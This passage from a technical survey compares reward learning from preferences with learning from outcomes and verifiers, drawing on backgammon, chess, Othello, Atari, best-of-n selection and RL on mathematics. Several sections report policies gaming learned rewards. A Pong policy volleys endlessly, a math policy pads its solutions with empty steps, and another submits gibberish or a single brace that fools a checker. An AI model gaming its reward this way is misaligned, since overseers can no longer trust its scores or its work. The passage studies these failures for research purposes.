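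The program's own play decided those trials, so they were not independent evidence. But tournament players then tried splitting, had some notable successes, and almost completely abandoned slotting. The self-play network of 1992 already preferred to split. A network trained on the experts' comparisons would have learned to slot, no matter how many comparisons were used.

Human knowledge was still useful as an input. Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, learned from expert games but also received hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. It won 65% of its games against Gammontool and half of 10,000 games against the best self-play network that lacked those features. In a conference version of the 1992 paper, Tesauro gave the same features to a self-play network with 80 hidden units, which won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. Measured by win rate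 against Gammontool, self-play's lead over expert training was about 8 points with the features and 6.8 without them, although the networks with features also differed in size. The features helped both kinds of training but did not remove the disadvantage of learning from experts' choices instead of results.

### Was it the training method or the game?

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair argued that temporal difference learning had little to do with TD-Gammon's success. They replaced it with crude hill-climbing. Their network had nearly 4,000 weights, all starting at zero. At each step they added random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, then played the two against each other. They played the games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the order of play reversed, which cancelled some of the luck. If the challenger won three games out of four, they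 moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later in training they required five wins out of six, then seven out of eight.

After 100,000 rounds, this player won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best hill-climbing result was about 45%. Pollack and Blair judged this roughly equal to the 1992 networks and credited self-play and the properties of backgammon. Backgammon has no draws, and even random moves eventually finish a game. The dice lead self-play into a wide range of positions, and the lead can change until late in the game. In a game without these properties, a program playing itself might keep repeating a narrow range of moves or keep drawing, and so stop improving. On this view, Tesauro's result might not carry over to other games.

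Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by testing the original 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each.

| Player trained on won games | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units | 40–45% |
| Temporal difference learning, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
| Temporal difference learning, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
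| Temporal difference learning, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

The fair comparison is between the two players with 20 hidden units, which differ by 11 to 16 points. Tesauro estimates that this equals 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, at least the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the best score was 41%. The weights had stayed so small that the network was effectively adding up separate values for each piece and point on the board, so it could not represent how one piece's value depends on the positions of the others.

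Every player in the table trained on wins, while Pubeval trained on expert preferences. Hill-climbing lost to Pubeval and temporal difference learning beat it, so which kind of training did better depended on the optimizer. Network size mattered too, since the smallest temporal difference network only roughly matched Pubeval. Pubeval is a linear function of the board, which puts it at a disadvantage against a network with hidden units.

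Pollack and Blair's doubts about other games have not held up as well. Go has no dice, yet DeepMind (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero on it entirely by self-play, starting from random moves. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. This shows that self-play can succeed without dice, at least when a powerful search algorithm helps choose the moves. The score does not measure the difference between learning from preferences and learning from results, because the losing program had trained first on human moves and then on its own games.

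### Chess annotations and the positions nobody annotates

Unlike Tesauro's expert, who recorded a choice for every position in the data, chess annotators comment on only some moves and positions. They mark moves with symbols that range from "!!" for a very good move to "??" for a very poor one, and mark positions as better for White, equal, or better for Black. Wirth and Fürnkranz turned these symbols into comparisons in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012). If one move in a position had a "!?" and another had a "??", they counted the position after the first move as preferred. A commercial database of 86,767 annotated games yielded 190,143 usable preferences. Fewer than 0.2% directly contradicted each other, so disagreement between annotators was not a serious problem.

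Wirth and Fürnkranz used the preferences to refit the weights in the evaluation function of Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program. The function is a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the difference in material and the safety of the king. They fitted the weights so that preferred positions scored higher, and left the program's search algorithm unchanged. They did this with six amounts of data, from 5% of the preferences to all of them, and entered the resulting programs in a tournament with the original Cuckoo and a version that drew new random weights for every evaluation.

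The random version reached an Elo rating of 2332 and the original 2966. The six preference-trained programs fell between about 2520 and 2640, at most about half of the way from the random version to the original. This shows that annotators' preferences contain useful information about chess. However, Cuckoo's original weights were tuned by hand, and weights trained on won games might have been better or worse, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain from training on results preference training can recover.

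It also shows that accuracy on comparisons can be a poor measure of playing strength. The fitted weights agreed with 65.1% of the preferences held back for testing and Cuckoo's original weights with 66.2%, but in play they differed by more than 300 Elo points. At a 300-point difference, the stronger side scores about 85%. A multilayer neural network agreed with 68.7% of the preferences, but its playing strength is unknown because Wirth and Fürnkranz could only plug a linear function into the program.

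A follow-up, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014), explains part of the shortfall. It added comparisons between annotated positions within the same game, which produced 5.05 million preferences. Programs trained on these played much better than those trained on move annotations alone. However, a program trained on a tenth of the games was nearly as strong as one trained on all of them, as one might expect with only 16 weights to fit.

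The fitted weights undervalued material, the most basic consideration in chess. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that annotators comment on positions where the evaluation is debatable and skip the obvious ones. Few annotators bother to note that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing, so the comparisons contain little evidence that queens are valuable.

To test this idea, they took positions that annotators had marked as decisively won and removed another piece, other than a pawn or the king, from the losing side. They then added comparisons that ranked the new positions even lower. This increased the number of preferences by 60% to 70%, and the resulting programs beat all the others trained on preferences, but the original Cuckoo remained stronger. Adding the final positions of games that ended in resignation did not improve the results further.

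Expert comparisons leave out absurd positions because the experts have already rejected them. This matters because a chess program searches through millions of positions that no sensible player would reach, and it has to reject the absurd ones. A program trained on results would learn the value of a queen by losing games without one.

### Othello, where preferences did better

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any lines of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Corners are valuable because a disc in a corner can never flip. Placing a disc next to an empty corner is often a mistake because it helps the opponent take the corner.

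*Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2014) compares two ways of training evaluation functions on 1,000 games from the French Othello league. Preference learning used only the moves, treating each chosen move as better than the legal alternatives. Outcome prediction used a version of temporal difference learning, with only the positions and the final result of each game. Both methods fitted a weighted sum of up to 6,561 board patterns, and the resulting players looked just one move ahead. No player in this comparison trained by self-play.

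The best version of preference learning chose the same move as the human expert 53% of the time in 1,000 other games, far more often than outcome prediction did. Preference learning also produced the stronger player.

The difference in how much information each method gets from a game explains much of this reversal. Tesauro points out that a game's result supplies about one bit, so a network with several thousand weights needs tens of thousands of games. Runarsson and Lucas had 1,000 games, whose results supplied about 1,000 bits for several thousand weights. A choice among eight legal moves can supply up to three bits, and those games contain almost 60,000 choices, so preference learning had up to 180 times as much information from the same games. Tesauro's self-play network overcame this disadvantage by playing 200,000 games.

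Runarsson and Lucas give a different reason, that a player needs to choose the right move but doesn't need to know its exact value. In an example from Tesauro's backgammon paper, move A gives an 84.6% chance of winning and move B gives 84.0%. A network that estimates these chances at 84.2% and 84.3% is very accurate but chooses the wrong move. A second network estimates 71.9% and 62.1%, which is badly wrong for both moves, but it chooses the right one. Preference learning rewards the second network, although outcome prediction rewards the first.

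This problem also appeared in Tesauro's simplest experiment, on taking pieces off the board. The self-play networks' estimates of the winning chances kept improving throughout training, but after several tens of thousands of games their moves usually got worse. The result of the game was the true reward, with no human judgement involved, but the networks were trained to predict that reward, which is not quite the same as being trained to obtain it.

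The weights that Runarsson and Lucas found for individual squares show that outcome prediction learned the value of corners but not the danger of the squares next to them. Late in the game, the player who took a corner has often flipped the neighbouring discs too, so owning those squares correlates with winning. Preference learning learned the danger because experts avoid those squares when choosing a move.

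A shortage of results is probably not the whole explanation, because the preference-trained player also beat opponents that had learned from many more games. One of them used the same 6,561 board patterns, which its designers had selected by simulated evolution over 150 generations, with 30,000 games of temporal difference training in each. The patterns were therefore chosen to suit training on results. The preference-trained player beat this opponent and every other one in a league of 17. It scored 1,134.5 out of 2,000 points against the strongest, which had trained by a mixture of temporal difference learning and competition among evolving players.

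One plausible reason is that the programs were restricted to looking one move ahead. A league player calculates several moves ahead before choosing, so the moves in the training data reflect some of that calculation. A weighted sum of patterns cannot do the calculation, but it can learn which moves tend to result from it. This helps less in backgammon, because the dice make long calculations impractical and good play depends mostly on judging the position.

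The ranking also changed with the opponents. In a smaller league that matched the two best players against weak ones, the player trained by evolution and temporal difference learning ranked above the preference-trained player. Runarsson and Lucas suggest that it had met a lot of poor play during training, while the preference-trained player had seen only games between strong players. The preference-trained player therefore had less experience of the positions that bad moves create, like the chess programs that never learned how bad it is to lose a queen.

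The method of fitting the preferences also mattered. Runarsson and Lucas fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the same expert moves, using an algorithm that was then a leading method for predicting moves in Go. With the larger set of patterns, it predicted about 42% of the expert moves, compared with 53% for the best preference learner, mainly because it accepted only yes-or-no features, while a pattern can occur several times on one board. A study that used this algorithm to represent preference learning would have underestimated how much can be learned from the comparisons.

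### Robots and Atari games, where comparisons can beat the score

In board games, the result comes only at the end. The simulated robot tasks and Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used give a score during play, so researchers can compare judgements with a more frequent reward.

On the eight robot tasks, policies trained with 700 synthetic comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons they did slightly better, although training on the learned reward was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better.

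Results varied more across the seven Atari games. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or approach training on the score. In Seaquest and Q*bert, the preference-trained policy learned more slowly but eventually came close, which it never did in Breakout or Space Invaders. Training on 5,500 human comparisons often gave results similar to training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Q*bert, however, the policy trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level. The researchers suspect that one- or two-second clips of that game are too confusing to judge.

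When a preference-trained policy beats one trained on the true score, the usual explanation is reward shaping, which means giving credit for steps towards a goal before the policy reaches it. Suppose a point in some game requires ten correct moves in a row, and an untrained policy gets each one right half the time. It scores in 1 attempt out of 1,024, and all its other attempts get the same score. If its attempts are compared in pairs, the scores differ in only about 1 pair in 512, while a judge who prefers the attempt that got further can rank 2 pairs in 3.

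Shaping came from two different sources in the experiments. On the robot tasks with 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the labels followed the true reward exactly, so no judge added partial credit. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model added it by giving positive scores to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. This fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that a policy can learn faster from a less accurate reward with more variance than from the true one.

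In Enduro, the human judges gave partial credit. Synthetic comparisons gave none, and policies trained on them had as much trouble as those trained on the score. The policy trained on human choices roughly matched DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the score, so the advantage of human choices over the score depends partly on which algorithm is used for the comparison. In Ant, the judges' preference for upright postures worked better than the true reward's existing bonus for staying upright.

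Shaping helps only when the partial credit leads towards the real goal. In another experiment on Enduro, the researchers themselves preferred clips in which the car stayed level with others. After about 1,300 comparisons, the policy had learned to drive alongside other cars for much of the game. The researchers intended this behaviour, but the same preferences would have failed to teach a policy to overtake, even though the early stages of learning would have looked like progress.

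The robot results also leave out one source of error by design. The original reward functions penalized large joint forces, which a person watching a video cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the true reward. This made the test of the learning method fairer, but it also means that the small gaps were measured only on goals that judges can see. With the penalty in place, human choices would not have trained the policy to use less force.

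Learning from comparisons instead of numbers did not itself hold the policies back. The researchers also fitted a reward model directly to the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games neither format was consistently better. As in Tesauro's backgammon networks, comparisons were a good format for training even when numerical scores were available.

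### When the comparisons stop too early

The timing of the comparisons mattered more. The endless volleys in Pong occurred when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning and did not update the reward model afterwards. The labels were synthetic, so human error did not cause the volleys.

The researchers explain that the early comparisons capture only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so most of the informative pairs of clips contrast losing a point with not losing one. A reward model can fit those pairs well by learning only that losing points is bad. The policy then becomes good at returning the ball, and after that it can improve only by winning points, which the reward model has learned very little about. The policy can now maximize the learned reward by keeping the ball in play forever. Fresh comparisons from this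 stage would include volleys that end in a won point, and would correct the mistake.

Tesauro's expert-trained network, the chess programs and the frozen reward model in Pong all had to evaluate positions that their comparisons did not cover. Self-play avoids this problem because the rules determine the result of every game, including games between bad players. Human judges can avoid it only by continuing to watch the policy as it changes. This was affordable in Atari games, where the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work and cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The judges needed only three to five seconds per pair because a short clip usually showed them enough to choose.

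## Picking the best of many samples with a learned scorer or with a checker

A solution to a mathematics problem takes much longer to judge than a clip of Pong, so researchers who study mathematics and code often use a learned reward to judge solutions. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to compare such a reward with a checker. Both select from the same n solutions to each problem, so any difference in accuracy comes only from which solutions they select.

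Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the n solutions is correct, and selected accuracy is the share for which the chosen solution is correct. A perfect checker finds a correct solution whenever one exists, so its selected accuracy equals coverage. The gap between a perfect checker and the learned reward is therefore coverage minus the learned reward's selected accuracy.

### How wrong acceptances limit the gain

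If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, about 10 of 100 samples are right and 90 are wrong. A learned scorer that accepts 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones accepts 9.5 right and 4.5 wrong on average, so a random pick from the accepted pool is right 68% of the time. Drawing 1,000 samples increases the pool to 95 right and 45 wrong solutions but leaves the share at 68%, whereas a perfect checker accepts only right solutions at either sample size.

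Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for this kind of selection:

selected accuracy = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here a is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted samples that are right, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the scorer accepts at least one sample. In the example, a = 0.095 and s = 0.14.

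| Samples (n) | Coverage | Accuracy with the learned scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 30 | 96% | 67% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 68% |

The ceiling depends heavily on how often the policy solves the problem. With the same error rates, 95% of accepted samples are correct on a problem the policy solves half the time, but only 16% are correct on one it solves 1% of the time. A scorer can therefore do well on easy problems and fail on hard ones, where selection could help most. When samples are plentiful, wrong acceptances matter far more than wrong rejections. Accepting every correct solution would raise the ceiling in the example from 68% to 69%, while cutting wrong acceptances from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 95%.

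### When more samples stop helping

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and a learned scorer they called a verifier. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained the verifier, a second model, to predict these labels.

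Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Gao's team later measured the same rise and fall using a gold model for the true reward, whereas Cobbe and colleagues used an answer key.

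In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended the search to 10,000 samples on 128 competition problems from MATH. Coverage with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%, so its gap to a perfect checker grew from 42 points to 57. Iyengar analysed the same data and reported that a single sample is right 27% of the time. That method therefore recovered about 24% of the gain a perfect checker would give over a single sample at 100 samples, and 20% at 10,000.

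Voting levels off because the extra coverage comes from problems where right answers are rare, and a rare answer does not win a vote. Selection by the reward model ArmoRM also levelled off, although a reward model could in principle pick out one right solution among thousands.

Some of this gap may come from lucky guesses, which count as right when only the final answer is checked. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with right answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. They did not check MATH solutions this way, and guessing seems more likely there at 10,000 samples. The small model Pythia-160M was right on only 0.27% of single attempts at MATH problems, yet its coverage reached 57%.

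### Unit tests as the scorer

When tests choose the answer, higher coverage directly increases the number of problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues from GitHub, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. However, the same tests chose and graded the programs, so a wrong program that passed would count as a success.

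Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled programs until one passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and then graded that program with the much more extensive tests of HumanEval+. One program wrongly converted decimals to integers but passed the ordinary tests because they contained only integers. Sampling more programs cannot raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

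Stopping early also helps when wrong programs do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for the four models they compared, even when computing is free. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

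Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Among wrong programs, the share that passes HumanEval's tests rises from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because their percentages are taken over different totals. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

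### Newer reward models and judges

Reward models built for mathematics do better than ArmoRM did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 356,000 problems with six solutions each in *AceMath*. They labeled most of the solutions right or wrong by comparing them with GPT-4o-mini's answers, then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Correctness rather than taste therefore determined the preferred solution in each pair. They tested the model on seven sets of problems, using it to choose among 8 solutions drawn from a pool generated by eight language models.

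| Way of choosing among 8 solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four general reward models | 61.3–62.8% |
| Majority vote | 65.0% |
| AceMath's 72-billion-parameter reward model | 69.5% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |

The general reward models did worse than counting votes, although they ranked near the top of a public test of reward models. The specialized model left a gap of 7.7 points. When it chose among solutions from a single 7-billion-parameter policy, its accuracy rose only from 72.6% with 8 samples to 74.4% with 128. Coverage can rise much faster over that range. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), coverage rose from 73.8% to 90.2% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, though with a different policy.

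Process reward models have had mixed results. In *TrajSelector* (2025), choosing at random among 32 solutions gave 46.4% accuracy, and choosing with a perfect checker gave 71.8%. Choosing with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave 52.3%, which is 23% of the possible gain, and choosing with an older model, Math-Shepherd, gave 46.7%, or 1% of the possible gain. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a larger benefit on MATH500, where Qwen's process reward model raised accuracy from 64.4% to 74.1%, averaged over six policies and sample counts between 8 and 128.

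Another approach is to train a language model to choose among candidates. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, and the model consistently beat majority voting in mathematics and code.

Judge models can make the same errors, which limits the value of collecting more verdicts. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right solutions but also 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong solutions were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, majority voting filtered out wrong answers, and using nine verdicts instead of one added 4.8 points at 64 samples.

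The best scorer also depended on the problems. Weaver, which combines many weaker scorers, selected correct solutions to 86–93% of the MATH500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it selected correct solutions to about 43% of the problems, compared with 46–49% using a single judge's verdicts.

### How well reward models rank right above wrong

Reward models look much better in tests on pairs of solutions. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, compared model-written answers to GSM8K problems with the reference solutions. The best reward model scored a wrong answer above the reference in only 3.11% of cases. That appears to be a percentage of all answers, including the right ones. If the answers came from the team's base model, which fails on 24% of GSM8K, the reward model misranked about 13%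 of the wrong ones.

Adding more wrong candidates lowers the scores sharply. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, includes a mathematics test that pairs one right solution with one wrong one. RewardMATH uses problems from the same MATH500 set but offers one right solution and nine wrong ones. Liu and colleagues list results on both:

| Scorer | RewardBench (1 right, 1 wrong) | RewardMATH (1 right, 9 wrong) |
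|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 10% |
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-20B | 95.1% | 34.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B | 97.1% | 68.9% |

The four general reward models all score about 95% or more on the pairs, but only 20% to 37% on RewardMATH. Having to score the correct solution above nine wrong ones instead of one explains only part of the drop. If a model got each comparison right with an independent probability of 98.7%, it would get all nine right 89% of the time. Under the same assumption, ArmoRM's 20.5% corresponds to getting only about 84% of comparisons right.

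Style probably explains much of the rest. In RewardBench's mathematics test, people wrote the right solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model can do well by recognizing human writing. In RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrote the right solutions and models wrote the wrong ones, so both are in a model's wording. The two specialized models in the table hold up much better, so the harder test is not out of reach for a learned scorer.

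Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, found a similar weakness on GSM8K. They sampled several answers to each problem and paired a random right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped substantially, and a non-trivial share of right answers scored below wrong answers to the same problem. They then kept only pairs in which the right answer scored at least 2 points higher, but the overall distributions still overlapped heavily.

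Every remaining pair was in the correct order, so the overlap that remained must come from differences between problems. This overlap does no harm in best-of-n, which compares only solutions to the same problem, but it means there is no single score above which every answer is right. The pairs that Pukdee and colleagues discarded are the ones that would mislead selection.

### Why pairwise accuracy overstates selection

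A pairwise test usually compares a right solution with one wrong solution. Best-of-n picks a right solution only if one outscores every wrong solution among the samples, and the highest-scoring wrong solution gets harder to beat as n grows.

For example, suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and the reward model ranks every right solution above 99% of the wrong ones but below the other 1%. Its pairwise accuracy is then 99%. Picking the highest-scoring of n samples succeeds only if they include a right solution and none of the overrated wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.991ⁿ − 0.891ⁿ, which is 10% for one sample, 60% for 10 and 74% for 25, but falls to 40% for 100 and 1% for 500.

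Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, make the point general. Pairwise accuracy on a problem determines only whether a second sample helps. At large n, success depends on whether right or wrong solutions have more of the extremely high scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, and wrong solutions have a lower mean μ_w but a wider spread σ_w than right ones, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

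n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and spread for right solutions. With a difference of 2 between the means and spreads of 1 and 1.6, pairwise accuracy is 86% and n* is about 260. The formula gives a rough scale and not the exact peak. If right solutions have the wider spread, accuracy approaches 100%, but the error shrinks only as a power of n, whereas with a checker it shrinks exponentially.

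A test set may contain problems of both kinds, so a flat average curve like the one for MATH could result from improvement on some problems cancelling out decline on others. Developers therefore need to measure selection directly. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this by reporting best-of-n accuracy separately from the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one.

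### What a fixed policy cannot show

Best-of-n selection cannot show whether a policy would learn to exploit the scorer, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. If the policy produces an output once in a million samples, choosing the best of 100 returns it at most once in 10,000 selections, however highly the reward model scores it. Training has no such limit, because repeated updates can make a rare output the policy's usual answer. A learned reward that falls only slightly short of a checker in selection may therefore fall far short of it after training.

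The gap can also be larger in selection than in training. A perfect checker picks a solution using the answer to the test problem itself, whereas a ground-truth-trained policy has used only the answers to its training problems. Training with a checker brought the 8-billion-parameter model of Lanchantin and colleagues to between 58% and 59% on Math500, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size, reached 82.9% coverage on MATH with 100 samples. A policy trained with the same kind of checker may therefore fall well short of coverage.

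## Reinforcement learning in mathematics with either reward

In mathematics, several groups have tested whether a policy learns to exploit a learned reward by training two policies that differ only in their reward. In some runs, the policy trained on the learned reward scores several points higher than the one trained on the answer key. In others, it ends far below its starting accuracy.

Most of these reward models were trained on solutions marked right or wrong, or on a larger language model's judgments, and almost none on human preferences. The runs therefore show the effect of replacing the checker with a trained model, without the added effect of human mistakes.

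### A learned reward on top of the answer key

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, kept the answer key and asked whether a learned reward could add anything to it. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured overoptimization.) They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO to maximize the average of

C + α · Σ r(k) − β · log(π / π_ref)

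Here C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, r(k) is the learned reward after step k of the solution, and α is its weight.

The two learned rewards were an outcome reward model and a process reward model. The outcome reward model was trained on solutions marked against the answer key. The process reward model was trained on solutions with labeled steps. A larger model continued the solution eight times from each step being labeled, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

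| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Answer key | 30.6% |
| Answer key + outcome reward | 30.6% |
| Answer key + process reward, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Answer key + process reward with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer key + process reward with Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer key + process reward with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward made no difference, probably because it only estimates C, which training already includes.

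Training with the process reward cut the model's original accuracy by more than half, because the policy learned to pad its solutions. Asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, ..., the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve" without doing any mathematics. These steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The rewards for this solution totalled 146.42, whereas a correct answer adds only 5 under the weights listed for the main runs.

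The labeling method may explain the high scores. It counts a step as correct if a model continuing from that step can reach the right answer, and an empty step doesn't prevent this.

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two repairs, which limit how much a solution can earn from its steps. Writing s(k) for the process reward model's score of step k, Clip replaces each reward with

r(k) = min(s(k) − η, 0)

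where η is a threshold. A step that scores above η earns nothing and a step below it loses reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta instead uses the drop from one step to the next:

r(k) = s(k) − s(k+1)

The next-to-last step's reward is its own score, and the last step's reward is zero. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8), 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3), 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The total equals the first step's score at any length, so padding a solution with extra steps doesn't increase it.

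With both repairs, training with the process reward gave results 0.9 points higher than training with the answer key alone. The researchers repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the repaired reward helped on every measure except one model's accuracy when it gave its single most likely answer. Two more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length, worked less well. On artificial solutions with repeated steps, either one could still give the padded version a higher reward than the correct one.

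### Replacing the answer key with a reward model

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on a reward model alone and another on a rule-based checker alone. The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter version of AceMath's, which learned from correct and incorrect solutions. The first policy's training is therefore close to preference learning with error-free labels.

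Both policies started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base and were trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems whose answers are easy to check. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 48.2% to 56.4% with the reward model and to 58.3% with the checker, so the gain with the reward model was 81% of the gain with the checker. With a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, the policy trained with the reward model scored slightly higher than the one trained with the checker, 38.1% against 37.6%.

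The researchers also trained on 2,000 problems for which a generated solution had failed the check. Some have answers in formats that the rules cannot match, and others may simply be hard. On these problems, the Qwen policy reached 55.1% when trained with the reward model, but only 47.4%, slightly below its starting point, when trained with the checker.

That 55.1% presumably comes from a version of the policy saved early in training. When Tao and colleagues tracked training on such problems with the reward model alone, the average learned reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. On the easily checked problems, accuracy climbed to about 80% and stayed there. The Qwen runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

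The paper lists identical scores on all four test sets for two reward-model policies, one trained on the hard-to-check problems and the other on a mixture. Separate runs are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one set of figures is probably a mistake.

### Learned checkers that receive the right answer

Rule-based rewards also make errors, mostly by rejecting right answers. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four training sets. They judged correctness by GPT-4o's comparison with the answer key. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules rejected 14% of right answers on average. For example, a rule may not recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The rules rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger policies,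 partly because those policies solve complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge.

A language model can compare an answer with the key more flexibly than rules can. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a two-stage checker, in which a language model re-examined only the answers the rules rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in the second stage, average accuracy on six test sets peaked at 58.3%, compared with 55.1% for rules alone. Those scores came from rule-based marking. When GPT-4o marked the answers instead, the advantage shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0.

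The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model to make it a better checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But after about 450 iterations of training a policy with it, the checker's rewards jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not, and accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish as its answer, which the checker often accepted. The policy's best result before the collapse was 58.1%, so comparing only best results would not have shown the failure.

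Fine-tuning had improved the checker on ordinary answers but made it easier to fool with unusual ones. It accepted 35% of wrong answers that began by claiming to be correct, up from 22% before fine-tuning. Two other checkers, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, accepted almost none.

*PRIME* (2026) tests how well checkers judge whether a solution's reasoning and answer are both sound. It reports that a checker's score on this benchmark strongly predicts how well a policy trained with that checker will do. This could hold as long as the policy's outputs resemble those in the benchmark, but the outputs may change during training. The gibberish that fooled Huang's checker appeared only after hundreds of iterations.

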